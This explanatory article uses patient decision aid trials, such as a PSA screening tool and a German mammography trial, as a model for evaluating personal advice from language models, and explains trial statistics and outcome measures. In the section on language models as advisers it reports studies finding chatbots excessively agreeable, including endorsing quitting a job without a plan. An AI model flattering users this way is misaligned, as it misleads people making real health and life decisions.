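# Patient decision aid trials as a model for testing health and life advice from language models

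## What patient decision aids are and why they are compared with AI advice

Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos and web tools that help people choose between medical options. Each one states the decision, gives the evidence on the options and helps the user work out what matters to them. Researchers have tested these tools in more than 200 randomised trials. Those trials offer a model for testing whether people benefit from the personal advice they now get from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

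### A decision about a blood test

A man of 60 with no symptoms may wonder whether to have a PSA test. The test measures his blood level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein that the prostate releases, and a high level can be a sign of cancer. *Prostate Cancer Screening*, a web tool written by the American health information company Healthwise and published by the hospital group PeaceHealth, takes him through the choice in five steps.

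He starts with the facts. The page lists two options, having the test and not having it, and gives figures from a large European study of men aged 55 to 69. Over 13 years, about 5 of every 1,000 men who had PSA tests died of prostate cancer, against about 6 of every 1,000 who did not. Testing also raised the number of men diagnosed with prostate cancer from about 68 to about 102 per 1,000. About 27 of the 1,000 men tested may have had treatment they did not need, with possible urinary, bowel and erection problems. About 170 of every 1,000 tests come back high, and about 129 of those are false alarms. The page also includes ratings of the evidence (moderate for the benefits, high for the risks) and a warning that the European study included no African Americans, who are at higher risk. A smaller American study found that testing saved no lives.

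A table then sets out the two options side by side, and four short personal stories follow. Eric, 56, has two children to put through college and would accept any treatment that might lengthen his life, so he chooses the test. Pieter, 67, declines it because he knows that his heart disease is far more likely to kill him and expects that a high result would only make him worry. In the other two stories, one person chooses the test and one declines.

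The user then sees four pairs of opposed statements about his values, such as wanting to find prostate cancer early and wanting to avoid the side effects of treatment, and marks which statement in each pair matters more to him. He can also add his own reasons. Next, he marks which way he is leaning, answers three factual questions, such as whether a high PSA always means cancer, and rates how sure he feels. His answers appear on a summary page that he can take to his doctor. The expert guidelines on the page advise men his age only to talk with a doctor about the pros and cons, and the tool never recommends one option over the other.

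Eric and Pieter have the same facts, and neither is making a mistake. Their decision is preference-sensitive, which means that more than one option is reasonable and the best choice depends on the person's values. By contrast, hardly anyone's values would favour going without antibiotics for bacterial meningitis. In its own PSA aid, Université Laval describes both having the test and not having it as acceptable, and notes that the major guidelines disagree. Researchers therefore cannot judge a PSA aid by counting how many men choose the test, because a higher count could be good or bad, depending on who the men are and what they want.

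### Definition and standards

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, has pooled the trials of these tools since 2003. Its latest update, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions, including heart treatments, cancer screening and joint replacement. The review defines a patient decision aid as a tool that, at a minimum, makes the decision explicit, provides evidence-based information about the options with their benefits and harms, and helps people clarify how they value the features of those options. Personal stories, such as those in the PSA tool, are optional.

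Researchers founded the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration in 2003. Stacey and Volk (2021), in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*, trace its origin partly to a worry that aids could be used to sway patients. Evidence was emerging that aids changed which treatments people had. Fewer patients chose a hysterectomy, or surgery for a herniated disc, once they knew of alternatives to an operation. This was welcome when the aid was unbiased, but a developer with something to sell could use an aid to push patients towards one option.

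More than 100 researchers, clinicians, patients and policy makers from 14 countries helped set the first criteria, which became a checklist of 74 items. Because that was a lot to apply, the collaboration later asked participants which omissions would put patients at risk of harmful bias, and then proposed a much shorter set of minimum standards. Washington State has used these criteria to certify decision aids since 2016, and clinicians there who use a certified aid gain extra legal protection.

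People have to rate the aids, and they can get a rating wrong. The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Prostate Cancer Screening*, an entry in a public inventory of decision aids, lists "No" for whether the Healthwise tool describes the harms of the options. The tool describes them at length, so the rating looks like a mistake. Anyone can open the tool's page and check.

### Language models as advisers

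A great deal of evidence supports patient decision aids, but not many people use them. Stacey and Volk acknowledge that few aids stayed in clinical use after their trials ended. Language models, by contrast, have many users but little evidence to support their advice.

Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 American adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026. They found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of adults use them to diagnose symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of American adults use chatbots for health information and advice at least once a month. The figure for 2024 was 17%, according to *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, a news report by the radio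 station KSYL. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that, by the company's own count, more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day.

Many of those questions are requests for information that involve no decision. The closest thing to a count of decisions is in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept only unique users, which left about 639,000. An automated classifier identified roughly 38,000 of these (6%) in which people asked what they should do in their own lives ("Should I…?"). Health and wellness made up 27% of them, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Claude's users are not a cross-section of the public, and the classifier will have made mistakes. But if the split is even roughly right, most of this advice falls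 outside health, and so outside what patient decision aid trials cover.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* that up to 20% of users regularly ask language models for personal advice, based on consumer surveys and usage data. This is higher than the previous figure but compatible with it, since it is a share of users rather than of conversations.

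A man who asks a chatbot his PSA question wants much of what the Healthwise tool offers: the options in plain language, their benefits and harms, and perhaps some help thinking about what he cares about. Either tool may change what he does next. These similarities make the decision aid trials an obvious place to look for methods for testing AI advice.

The comparison between decision aids and AI advice is limited because an aid's developer fixes the decision and the list of options before anyone uses it. People who consult a language model bring their own problem, often half formed, and the options take shape during the conversation. For example, someone may start by asking how to word an email to a manager and end up discussing whether to resign.

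Language models also give direct recommendations, whereas the IPDAS criteria call for decision aids to present options in a balanced, non-directive way. Some of these recommendations are poor. Anthropic's examples of bad guidance include a model agreeing that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

A language model's advice can also vary more between users than a decision aid does. Some decision aids tailor their content, but within a fixed layout. Mayo Clinic's *Anticoagulation Choice*, for people deciding whether to take a drug that prevents blood clots, starts from the patient's medical situation and shows how many in "100 people like you" would have a stroke within five years, with and without the drug. In a conversation with a language model, the choice of facts, the emphasis and the verdict can all change with how a person tells the story and reacts to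 the replies. Anthropic found that Claude was excessively agreeable in 9% of guidance conversations where the user did not push back, and in 18% of those where the user did. A printed table of harms stays the same even if the reader dislikes it. The variation also makes ratings harder to check, because a language model has no single page that anyone can open to catch a rating error, as they can with the Healthwise page.

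The setting also differs. Developers design decision aids to accompany counselling by a clinician, but some people in Anthropic's sample had turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional.

### How a randomised trial works and how to read one

Of the Americans in the Pew survey who use chatbots for health, 47% call the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% call it somewhat helpful. These ratings are weak evidence of benefit because nobody can observe how the same people would have fared without the chatbot. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in its transcripts, which cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead.

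A randomised trial supplies that missing comparison. Researchers randomly assign people to get either the tool or something else, then measure everyone in the same way. If the groups are large enough, chance spreads age, illness, optimism and everything else roughly evenly between them, so a later difference that is too big to be luck must come from the tool. Researchers use the people who do not get the tool, called the control group, to estimate what would have happened to the others without it. What the control group receives instead (nothing, a general leaflet, a chat about something else) determines what a difference between the groups can mean.

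The simplest result is a mean difference, which is the average score in the group with the tool minus the average in the control group. For example, in the Cochrane review, people who used decision aids scored on average 11.90 points higher on knowledge tests marked out of 100.

Any such figure is an estimate, and the 95% interval around it shows how precise the estimate is. Strictly, if researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. In practice, one can read the interval as the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For example, the Cochrane figures show that appointments lasted 1.5 minutes longer when doctor and patient used an aid together during them, with an interval from 0.79 to 2.20 minutes. The whole range is above zero, so the aid almost certainly added some time. When patients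 used the aid beforehand, appointments were 2.97 minutes shorter on average, but this estimate comes from only 420 people, and its interval runs from 7.84 minutes shorter to 1.90 minutes longer. Because that interval includes zero, the result might be summarized as "no difference", but it is compatible with both a useful saving of time and no saving at all. A narrow interval around zero would be much better evidence that a tool has no effect.

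For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often report a risk ratio, the share of people with the outcome in one group divided by the share in the other. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Using the rounded figures in the PSA tool, the risk ratio for a prostate cancer diagnosis is 102 divided by 68, or 1.5. For death from prostate cancer, it is 5 divided by 6, or about 0.83. Describing the second result as a 17% reduction in deaths gives a different impression from describing it as one fewer death per 1,000 men.

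Well-being brings a further complication, since one trial may use a 10-point scale of life satisfaction and another a 27-point scale of depression. To compare them, researchers divide the mean difference by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores ordinarily spread between people:

effect in SD units = (mean with the tool − mean in the control group) ÷ SD

If scores on a knowledge test had an SD of 20 points, a gain of 11.90 points would be an effect of about 0.6 SD. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested, as a rule of thumb, that 0.2 SD is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. An improvement of 0.2 SD would move a person from the middle of the control group to above about 58% of it.

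A trial of the PSA tool could test whether men learned the facts, whether their choices matched their values, or whether they were happier a year later, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another. People may also follow advice without ending up better off. Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a trial of 2,302 British adults in which about three quarters of those who discussed a personal problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o later reported following its advice. After two to three weeks, the people who had discussed a problem were no better off than those who had chatted with the same model about their hobbies.

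## How trials measure the quality of a decision

Researchers who test decision aids mostly measure how good the decision was, and pay less attention to whether people end up healthier or happier. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* (Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues, 2013) gives several reasons for this. People facing the same preference-sensitive decision want different results. Some patients, for example, turn down chemotherapy that might lengthen their lives because they dread the side effects more than an earlier death. Results also depend on luck, so someone who makes a reasonable, well-informed choice to have surgery can still suffer a rare complication.

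Researchers measure decision quality, the extent to which people make an informed choice that matches their values and then carry it out. They also assess the decision-making process by measuring whether people feel informed, feel clear about what matters to them, and take part in the decision.

### One trial from start to finish

Reder and Kolip (2017), in *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?*, tested an online aid for German women who were about to receive their first invitation to breast screening. They drew a random sample of 7,400 women aged 50 from population registers in Westphalia-Lippe and wrote to them three weeks before the invitation was due. Of these, 1,206 (16%) agreed to take part. Women who answer such a letter may well be more interested in reading about screening than those who ignore it, so the aid might help the average woman less.

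The women faced a real decision with a deadline. The 2017 edition of Cochrane's review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* excluded trials in which people made hypothetical choices.

Reder and Kolip used a random number generator to assign each woman to a group. Both groups received the screening programme's ordinary 12-page brochure, and one group also received the decision aid. The aid uses 200 small figures, one for each woman, to show what happens to 200 women who have a mammogram every two years for 20 years, and compares this with no screening. The user then sorts the facts into those for screening, those against it and those that are neither. She rates how important each fact is to her and makes a choice.

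The women filled in three online questionnaires, the first before anyone had seen the aid. Two weeks later, the aid group received the second questionnaire with a link to the aid, while the control group received only the questionnaire. Until then, no woman knew which group she was in. The third questionnaire followed three months later, when the screening appointment should have passed. All three covered knowledge, attitude to screening and decisional conflict. Before the appointment, the researchers also asked whether the women intended to go. Afterwards, they asked whether the women had gone and whether they regretted their decision.

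Many trials also involve a clinician. In 89 of the 105 trials in the 2017 Cochrane review, patients used the aid before an appointment, and in the other 16 they used it during one.

### What people know

The German knowledge test had seven multiple-choice questions. Women had to know, for example, that a positive mammogram is not a diagnosis, that screening misses some cancers, and that it leads some women to have treatment they do not need. Only one question, on how many of the women screened receive a positive result, asked for a number.

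The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* converts scores on knowledge tests to a scale from 0 to 100. In the 2024 edition, people who used an aid scored an average of 11.90 points higher than people who received usual care (95% confidence interval 10.60 to 13.19; 107 trials, 25,492 people). On a seven-question test, that is a little less than one extra correct answer. The review rates this evidence as high-certainty, which means that further research is very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate. The 2017 edition, which found a slightly larger gain, reports average scores of 57 with usual care and 70 with an aid.

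The researchers in these trials based their questions on the content of the aid, so people in the aid group had often just read the answers. That is reasonable up to a point, because the aid is supposed to teach those facts, but a high score does not show that people understood anything beyond them. The German test was fairer than it might have been, because every woman received a brochure that covered most of the same topics. Researchers also often write a new test for their own trial. Sepucha and colleagues counted 59 knowledge tests in 86 trials, and 36 of them were new.

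The evidence on aids for a particular decision can also be weaker than the evidence on decision aids in general. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, a separate review of 19 trials, found only low-quality evidence that these aids improve men's knowledge.

Some researchers measure risk perception separately by asking people to estimate the chance of an outcome and counting the answer as accurate if it fits the evidence for similar patients. A man who had used the Healthwise PSA tool would be right to say that about 6 in 1,000 men die of prostate cancer over 13 years without testing, and wrong to say 60. In the 2024 review, people who used an aid were 1.94 times as likely to have accurate risk perceptions (interval 1.61 to 2.34; 25 trials, 7,796 people; high certainty). In the 2017 review, where the risk ratio was 2.10, about 269 in 1,000 people judged the risks accurately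 with usual care and 565 in 1,000 with an aid, so more than four in ten aid users still judged them inaccurately.

### How sure people feel

Researchers usually measure decisional conflict with the Decisional Conflict Scale, which Annette O'Connor published in 1995. As *Item response theory analysis and properties of decisional conflict scales* describes it, the most common version has 16 statements in five groups, or subscales:

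- feeling informed
- being clear about one's values
- having support
- feeling certain
- having made an effective decision, which only people who have already decided rate

One statement reads "I understand the options", and another "It is clear which benefits and harms matter most to me". People answer each one on a scale from 0 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). The total score is then:

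score = (sum of the 16 answers ÷ 16) × 25

Someone who agrees with ten statements and neither agrees nor disagrees with the other six has a sum of 10 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 22, and a score of about 34. Higher scores mean more conflict. People who score 25 or lower tend to follow through on their decisions, and people who score above about 38 tend to put them off. Someone who answers "agree" to every statement scores 25. Some researchers set the upper threshold at exactly 37.5, which is halfway between the scores for answering "agree" and "neither" throughout.

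In the 2024 review, people given a decision aid scored an average of 10.02 points lower on the subscale for feeling uninformed (interval 7.74 to 12.31 lower; 58 trials, 12,104 people) and 7.86 points lower on the subscale for being unclear about their values (6.02 to 9.69 lower; 55 trials, 11,880 people). The reviewers rate both results as high-certainty. Each subscale has three statements, and moving one answer from "neither" to "agree" lowers the score by 8.3 points, so the average benefit is about one step on one statement.

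The change of 10.02 points can also be compared with the spread between patients. In *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*, 48 patients completed the subscale on feeling informed, and their scores had an SD of 31.78. If that spread were typical, the change would be about 0.3 SD, a fairly small effect. This comparison is a rough guide at best because the sample was small and the patients were very ill.

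These subscales record how informed people feel. A man who has read one enthusiastic leaflet about PSA testing may feel fully informed about the test but be wrong about most of it. The 2017 review therefore treated feeling informed as part of the process and used knowledge tests to judge whether people were actually informed.

The subscales also vary in quality. Researchers often check a scale with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to related questions move together. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and many researchers want at least 0.7. *The influence of spirituality on decision-making in palliative care outpatients* reported an alpha among 95 patients of 0.93 for clarity about values and 0.83 for feeling informed, but only 0.51 for uncertainty and 0.42 for support. Cochrane's headline results use the values and informed subscales, which both passed the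 0.7 threshold in this sample.

### Who makes the decision

A patient can know the facts and still leave the decision to the doctor. Researchers commonly measure how often this happens by adapting the Control Preferences Scale, which has five statements ranging from the patient making the final decision alone to the doctor making it alone. Two statements describe the patient in control, two describe the doctor in control and one describes a shared decision. On the original scale, patients choose the role they would like, but in many trials they choose the role they felt they had.

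In the 2024 review, people who used an aid were less likely to report that the clinician had controlled the decision (risk ratio 0.72, interval 0.59 to 0.88; 21 trials, 4,348 people; high certainty). In the 2017 review, more patients who used an aid said they had made the decision themselves (risk ratio 1.28), while the share who described a joint decision hardly changed (0.95, interval 0.83 to 1.10). Researchers do not agree on whether an aid should increase shared decisions or decisions by the patient alone, so the reviewers count only the fall in clinician control as an improvement. Even that may not be an improvement for a patient who would rather have the doctor decide.

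### Whether the choice fits the person's values

Values-choice congruence, the agreement between what matters to people and the option they choose, is the hardest of these outcomes to measure. Some researchers ask patients which treatment they want and check whether they got it. Others ask patients to rate their goals and use a statistical model to test how well those ratings predict their choices. The most common method in the Cochrane trials is the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Informed Choice, which combines knowledge, attitude and action to classify a choice as informed or uninformed.

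Suppose a woman named Karin takes part in the German trial and answers five of the seven knowledge questions correctly. Reder and Kolip decided in advance that four was enough. Karin then rates screening on four five-point scales, each scored from −2 to +2, which add up to her attitude score. The trial's protocol, also titled *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?*, includes scales such as important to unimportant and beneficial to harmful. Karin finds screening fairly important (+1), neither good nor bad (0), somewhat harmful (−1) and slightly unappealing (−1). Her total is −1, and any score below 0 counts as a negative attitude. She has made an informed choice because she knows enough about screening and her decision not to go fits her attitude.

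Small changes would reverse the verdict:

| Knowledge (out of 7) | Attitude (−8 to +8) | Goes for screening? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | No | Informed |
| 5 | −1 | Yes | Uninformed |
| 3 | −1 | No | Uninformed |
| 5 | 0 | No | Uninformed |

In the last row, Karin has changed one answer by one step. Her score of 0 now counts as a positive attitude, so staying at home is scored as inconsistent with it, although a woman with no strong feelings could sensibly make either choice.

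Other studies use different cut-offs. *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, a Dutch study of pregnant women, left a neutral band in the middle of the attitude scale, and Karin's −1 would fall inside it. The study also added a fourth component, whether the woman had deliberated. The Italian protocol *Personalised informed choice on evidence and controversy on mammography screening* sets a much higher threshold for a positive attitude, at least 24 on a scale from 6 to 30. A woman who gives a mildly favourable answer to five questions and a neutral answer to the sixth scores 23. If she then plans to attend screening, the researchers would class her choice as uninformed, however much she knows.

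The cutoff for adequate knowledge also varies between trials. *Evaluator-blinded trial evaluating nurse-led immunotherapy DEcision Coaching*, a protocol for a trial with multiple sclerosis patients, defines adequate knowledge as the score that the top 30% of patients reached at the start. *Effectiveness of a decision aid for colorectal cancer screening*, a Danish study, rejects such cutoffs as too arbitrary. It reports knowledge and attitude as full scales and does not combine them. It also takes screening attendance from a national database rather than from people's own reports.

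Reder and Kolip excluded from the calculation women who were still undecided at the second questionnaire, since these women had no choice to classify. But decision aids reduce the number of undecided people, by about a third in the 2017 review. Excluding undecided people can therefore remove different kinds of people from each group and undo some of the balance that randomisation created.

In the pooled results from these methods, people who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values (interval 1.44 to 2.13). This result comes from 21 of the 209 trials, with 9,377 people, and the 2024 reviewers rate it as moderate-certainty. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a summary for the public, explains that confidence is lower because few trials measured this outcome. In 2017, with only ten such trials, the reviewers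 rated the evidence as low-certainty, partly because researchers had no agreed way to measure how well choices matched people's values.

A more serious problem is that the combined measure can improve when congruence does not. For example, 80% of people in both groups might act in line with their attitudes, while 35% of the control group and 65% of the aid group pass the knowledge test. If passing the test is independent of acting on one's attitude, 28% of the control group (0.80 × 0.35) and 52% of the aid group (0.80 × 0.65) make an informed choice. The risk ratio is about 1.86, entirely because more people in the aid group passed the knowledge test.

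This may be part of what happened in the real trials. The 2017 reviewers found six trials that measured congruence without taking knowledge into account, and overall these showed no difference between aids and usual care. Sepucha and colleagues had already raised a similar concern. Some versions of the combined measure check only whether people have adequate knowledge, feel clear about their values and can name a preferred option, without comparing their values with their choices. A better result on these versions may only count the improvements in knowledge and decisional conflict a second time.

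The six trials are not strong evidence that aids fail to improve congruence, because they used different methods and the reviewers could not pool their results. In one trial of a PSA aid, among men who used the aid, those who declined the test were less worried about prostate cancer than those who asked for it. In the usual-care group, worry was similar whatever men chose. One would expect this pattern if the aid had helped men act on their concerns.

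There is also a good argument for including knowledge, which is that a measure without it would count some misinformed choices as successes. Suppose a woman likes the idea of mammograms and attends because she believes they prevent cancer. She has acted on her values, but only because she is mistaken about what the test does. Researchers can meet both concerns by reporting the combined result alongside its parts, so that readers can see whether knowledge alone produced the gain.

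### Blinding, timing and reporting

Participants in a trial know whether they have used a decision aid, whereas a drug trial can hide who received the drug by giving the control group a placebo. People who used the aid may say they feel better informed because they think they should. In the 2024 review, 161 of the 209 trials gave too little information for the reviewers to judge whether participants and staff knew who was in which group. Lack of blinding is a bigger problem for ratings of conflict and involvement than for knowledge tests, because wanting to please the researchers does not help people answer factual questions correctly. Clinicians can also weaken the comparison by passing on what they learned from the aid to patients in the control group. This could have happened in two trials in the 2017 review, where the same doctors saw patients from both groups before the patients answered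 the questions.

The timing of the questions can also change the result. If researchers ask straight after people use the aid, they miss whatever the doctor says next. If they wait too long, hindsight may lead a patient who had a bad complication to remember a careful decision as a careless one. Sepucha and colleagues report that some researchers want to measure the process only before and immediately after people use the aid, while others argue that trials should follow people for longer because they go on reinterpreting a decision after they have made it.

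The German trial would have reported a much larger benefit if it had stopped after the second questionnaire. About 30% of the control group made an informed choice, as the measure defines it, both at that point and three months later. Based on Reder and Kolip's odds ratios, the figure for the aid group was about 62% at first and 39% at follow-up. Part of the drop may be due to forgetting, and part may be due to a change in what the researchers counted, since they used women's intentions at first and their actual attendance later.

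Readers also need to know whether a questionnaire gives consistent results (reliability) and measures what the researchers say it measures (validity). Researchers can check validity by giving the test to people who ought to do well. In a trial for men with enlarged prostates, researchers gave their knowledge test to 12 urology nurses, who got 85% of the answers right, compared with 48% for patients. *Are We Improving?* (Trenaman, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) examined 49 trials with 109 measures of decision quality or process. The trial papers gave information on reliability for only 23% of the measures and on validity for only 6%.

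These percentages describe what researchers reported, and the measures themselves may be better than the reporting. Trenaman and colleagues did not look up earlier publications, which might contain more details, but they did count reliability as reported when a paper only cited another study as proof of it. Reporting was also weakest for the measures that matter most to decision quality, with reliability data for only 6 of 48 knowledge measures and 1 of 12 congruence measures. Even a well-tested scale needs checking again in a new group of patients, because a questionnaire that works for one group may confuse another.

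The problem extends beyond decision aids. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) brought together 16 systematic reviews and found no consensus on how to define or measure an informed choice. Ten of the reviews noted that researchers kept inventing new measures when they could have used existing ones, which makes trials hard to compare.

To deal with some of this, Sepucha and other researchers published SUNDAE (Standards for Universal Reporting of Patient Decision Aid Evaluation) in 2018. This checklist helps researchers give a complete account of a trial, including evidence on how well their measures perform. The trials that Trenaman and colleagues examined came out too early to show whether it has helped. In *Systematic Review of Patient Decision Aids for Stroke Prevention Therapy*, which covers a small number of studies of people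 with an irregular heartbeat, only one study had followed the checklist. Researchers can follow it and still use a poor knowledge test, although readers would be more likely to notice.

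## What decision aids do for anxiety, regret and quality of life

Some researchers have asked how people felt in the weeks and months after a decision, partly because they hoped better decisions would leave people happier or healthier, and partly because they feared decision aids could do harm. Sepucha and colleagues mention that aids might make patients anxious by showing them how uncertain medicine is, or leave them feeling abandoned if the doctor hands over a decision instead of sharing it. A finding of no difference is therefore reassuring about harm, though disappointing to anyone who hoped for a benefit.

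### Regret

Researchers usually measure regret with the Decision Regret Scale, which converts people's ratings of five statements, such as "It was the right decision", into a score from 0 (no regret) to 100. In the 2024 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, people who used an aid scored on average 1.23 points lower than those who received usual care (95% interval from 3.05 lower to 0.59 higher; 22 trials, 3,707 people). Moving one answer by one step changes the score by 5 points, so the average difference is about a quarter of a step on one statement.

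The reviewers describe this as no difference. Finding no difference is weaker than showing that two groups are equal for practical purposes, which requires researchers to decide how large a difference would matter and then find that the whole interval lies within that limit. The regret result comes close to this standard. In many of the trials, regret scores have an SD of around 16 points, so the average benefit is less than 0.1 SD and the most favourable end of the interval is about 0.2 SD. The reviewers rate the evidence as high-certainty.

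In its summary for the public, Cochrane is confident that decision aids "did not cause any unwanted effects such as regret". The same figures show that the aids also do little to prevent regret.

Individual trials vary more than the average suggests. Seven of the 105 trials in the 2017 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* measured regret. In one, from 2013, Lam and colleagues gave an aid to women with breast cancer who were considering surgery. One month after the operation, regret was similar in the women who had used the aid and the control group. At four months, the aid group scored 18.8 for regret and the control group 24.4 (P = 0.026). At ten months, the scores were 20.1 and 24.6 (P = 0.014). A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the aid had no effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically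 significant if P is below 0.05.

Légaré and colleagues found the opposite in 2012, when doctors and patients used an aid together to decide about antibiotics for coughs and colds. Two weeks later, patients in the aid group had more regret, 12.4 points against 7.6, a difference of 4.8 points (interval 0.9 to 8.7). The 2017 reviewers counted Lam's differences of about 5 points as a benefit but recorded this one as "no clinically significant difference". They also wrote that the other six trials found no statistically significant difference, which is wrong for Légaré's trial because the interval excludes zero. Both results are probably too small for many patients to notice, and the reviewers should have treated them alike.

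Decision aids may reduce regret more in breast cancer than elsewhere. In *Impact of Decision Aids for Shared Decision-Making*, Sdinami, Conti and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 studies of aids for women with early breast cancer. Besides Lam's trial, they describe lower regret among women with low incomes or poor health literacy in a 2021 study of a picture-based aid and in two earlier studies. Surgery for breast cancer is hard to reverse, so these women may have had more to regret. But Sdinami and colleagues could not pool the results, and a list of studies that found an effect is weaker evidence than an average across all the studies that tested for one.

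### Anxiety

Researchers have measured anxiety more often than any other aspect of well-being. In the 2017 review, 31 of the 105 trials measured it, 24 of them with the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, a questionnaire that includes a section on how tense or worried people feel at that moment. Eighteen trials used the questionnaire within a month of the aid. Two of these found significantly lower anxiety in the aid group, and none found it significantly higher.

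Montgomery and colleagues (2007) ran the larger of the two trials, with women deciding how to give birth after an earlier caesarean. At 37 weeks of pregnancy, anxiety scores averaged 38.7 among 196 women who had used an aid and 42.1 among 195 in the control group, a difference of about 0.3 SD. Protheroe and colleagues (2007) ran the other, with about 120 women choosing a treatment for heavy periods. Two weeks after the aid, anxiety scores were 11.6 among women who had used it and 12.2 among those who had not.

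If aids had no effect on anxiety, 18 independent trials would produce two or more significant results in either direction about 23% of the time, and two or more in favour of the aid about 7% of the time. Chance is therefore a reasonable explanation, though not the only one. The trials without significant results also slightly favoured the aid. The review gives separate averages for both groups in 14 of the 18 trials, and anxiety was lower with the aid in nine, higher in four and equal in one. These results are consistent with either a very small benefit or no benefit.

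Any early benefit does not seem to last. No trial found a significant difference in state anxiety at one month (two trials), three months (six), about six months (four) or a year (two). Many of these trials had fewer than 100 people in each group. The reviewers did not pool the anxiety scores as they did the knowledge scores, so no single interval shows how large an effect the trials could have missed. The evidence of no effect is weaker for anxiety than for regret, even though more trials measured anxiety.

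It is also unclear what a good result for anxiety would be. *Is anxiety a suitable measure of decision aid effectiveness* (2003), a review of 26 trials, found ten that measured anxiety, and no aid in those ten raised it above the level with usual care. The review also notes that raised anxiety is associated with more effective ways of making decisions, as well as with stressful medical procedures. A man who learns from an aid that PSA testing can lead to incontinence may worry more for a week and think harder as a result. If he stayed perfectly calm, he might not have taken in the information. However, few people would accept lasting distress for the sake of a careful choice.

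### Depression

Only six of the 105 trials measured depression. According to the text of the 2017 review, just one of them, Lam's trial, found a difference. Women who had used the aid had lower depression scores ten months after surgery (6.7 against 11.9 on a scale converted to 0–100, P = 0.001). This is about 0.4 SD, a fairly large effect for a decision aid. But the two groups had identical averages at one week and one month, and the aid group scored slightly higher at four months. Anxiety scores did not differ at any of the four times.

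The review's table contains a second difference that is missing from its text. In 2010, Van Peperstraten and colleagues tested a package of measures that included an aid for couples deciding how many embryos to transfer during fertility treatment. Before the fertility treatment began, 13% of the aid group showed signs of depression on a standard questionnaire, compared with 4% of the control group (P = 0.01). The difference had almost disappeared at a later measurement.

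More recent reviews have not settled the matter. Sdinami and colleagues found three breast cancer studies that measured both anxiety and depression. None found a difference in anxiety, and two found less depression with the aid, but one of the two is Lam's trial again. In a 2023 trial by Marziliano and colleagues, more women in the aid group than in the control group had clinically significant distress. That result calls for caution because its P value (0.05) is on the border of significance. Sdinami and colleagues suggest that it is hard to separate the effect of an aid from the strain of having cancer, but this is a weaker reason for caution, because women in both groups had cancer and randomisation should balance that strain between them.

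Some decision aids help patients choose a treatment for depression. Perestelo-Perez, Rivero-Santana and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a decision aid for patients with depression*, report that earlier trials of such aids found no effect on the severity of depression. In their own trial, 147 patients in Tenerife either used an aid on antidepressants and psychotherapy or received usual care. The aid reduced decisional conflict by about 10 points out of 100. The researchers measured depression only at the start, so they could not tell whether anyone became less depressed.

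*Impact of a Digital Decision Aid* (Auyeung, Mak and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of an aid for 148 adults in Hong Kong who had symptoms of depression and were choosing between face-to-face therapy and a guided online programme. For 15 minutes, one group used the aid and the other searched the web for mental health information. Decisional conflict fell further in the aid group, and more of its members preferred the online programme. Participants completed the final questionnaire straight after the session, before anyone could have started treatment, so this trial could not show an effect on depression either.

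### Health and symptoms

The 2001 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* mentions benefits for general health in two of three trials. By the 2014 edition, 11 trials had measured general health, and people who used aids did not appear to differ from the comparison groups.

Eleven trials in the 2017 edition compared the general health of people who used an aid with that of people who received usual care. Most used the SF-36, a 36-question survey with separate scores for areas such as physical function, pain and mood, or its 12-question version. None of the seven trials that reported scores for mental health or social function found a difference in either. Three trials found a difference in another area. Barry and colleagues (1997) reported better general health and physical function among men who had used an aid on treatments for an enlarged prostate.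 The other two trials tested aids for women with abnormal uterine bleeding. Kennedy and colleagues (2002) found that physical problems interfered less with the women's daily activities, while Vuorma and colleagues (2003) found that emotional problems interfered less. If aids really helped women with this condition, one would expect both trials to find improvements in the same area.

Seven trials measured symptoms or quality of life for a particular condition, and five found no significant effect. In Protheroe's trial, one of the exceptions, women with heavy periods rated their quality of life at 59.3 out of 100 six months after using the aid, compared with 50.9 in the control group (P = 0.03). The difference is about 0.3 SD.

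The other exception was Barry's trial, which followed 104 men with the aid and 117 without it. The reviewers say urinary symptoms improved more with the aid, though not significantly. But their table shows that symptoms had improved slightly more in the aid group at six months and more in the control group at 12 months. A second questionnaire asked how much the symptoms affected the men's lives. On this measure the aid group had improved more at three, six and 12 months, though never significantly. Perhaps the aid helped men who could live with their symptoms to avoid an operation, so that they kept the symptoms but minded them less. Differences this small could also be due to chance.

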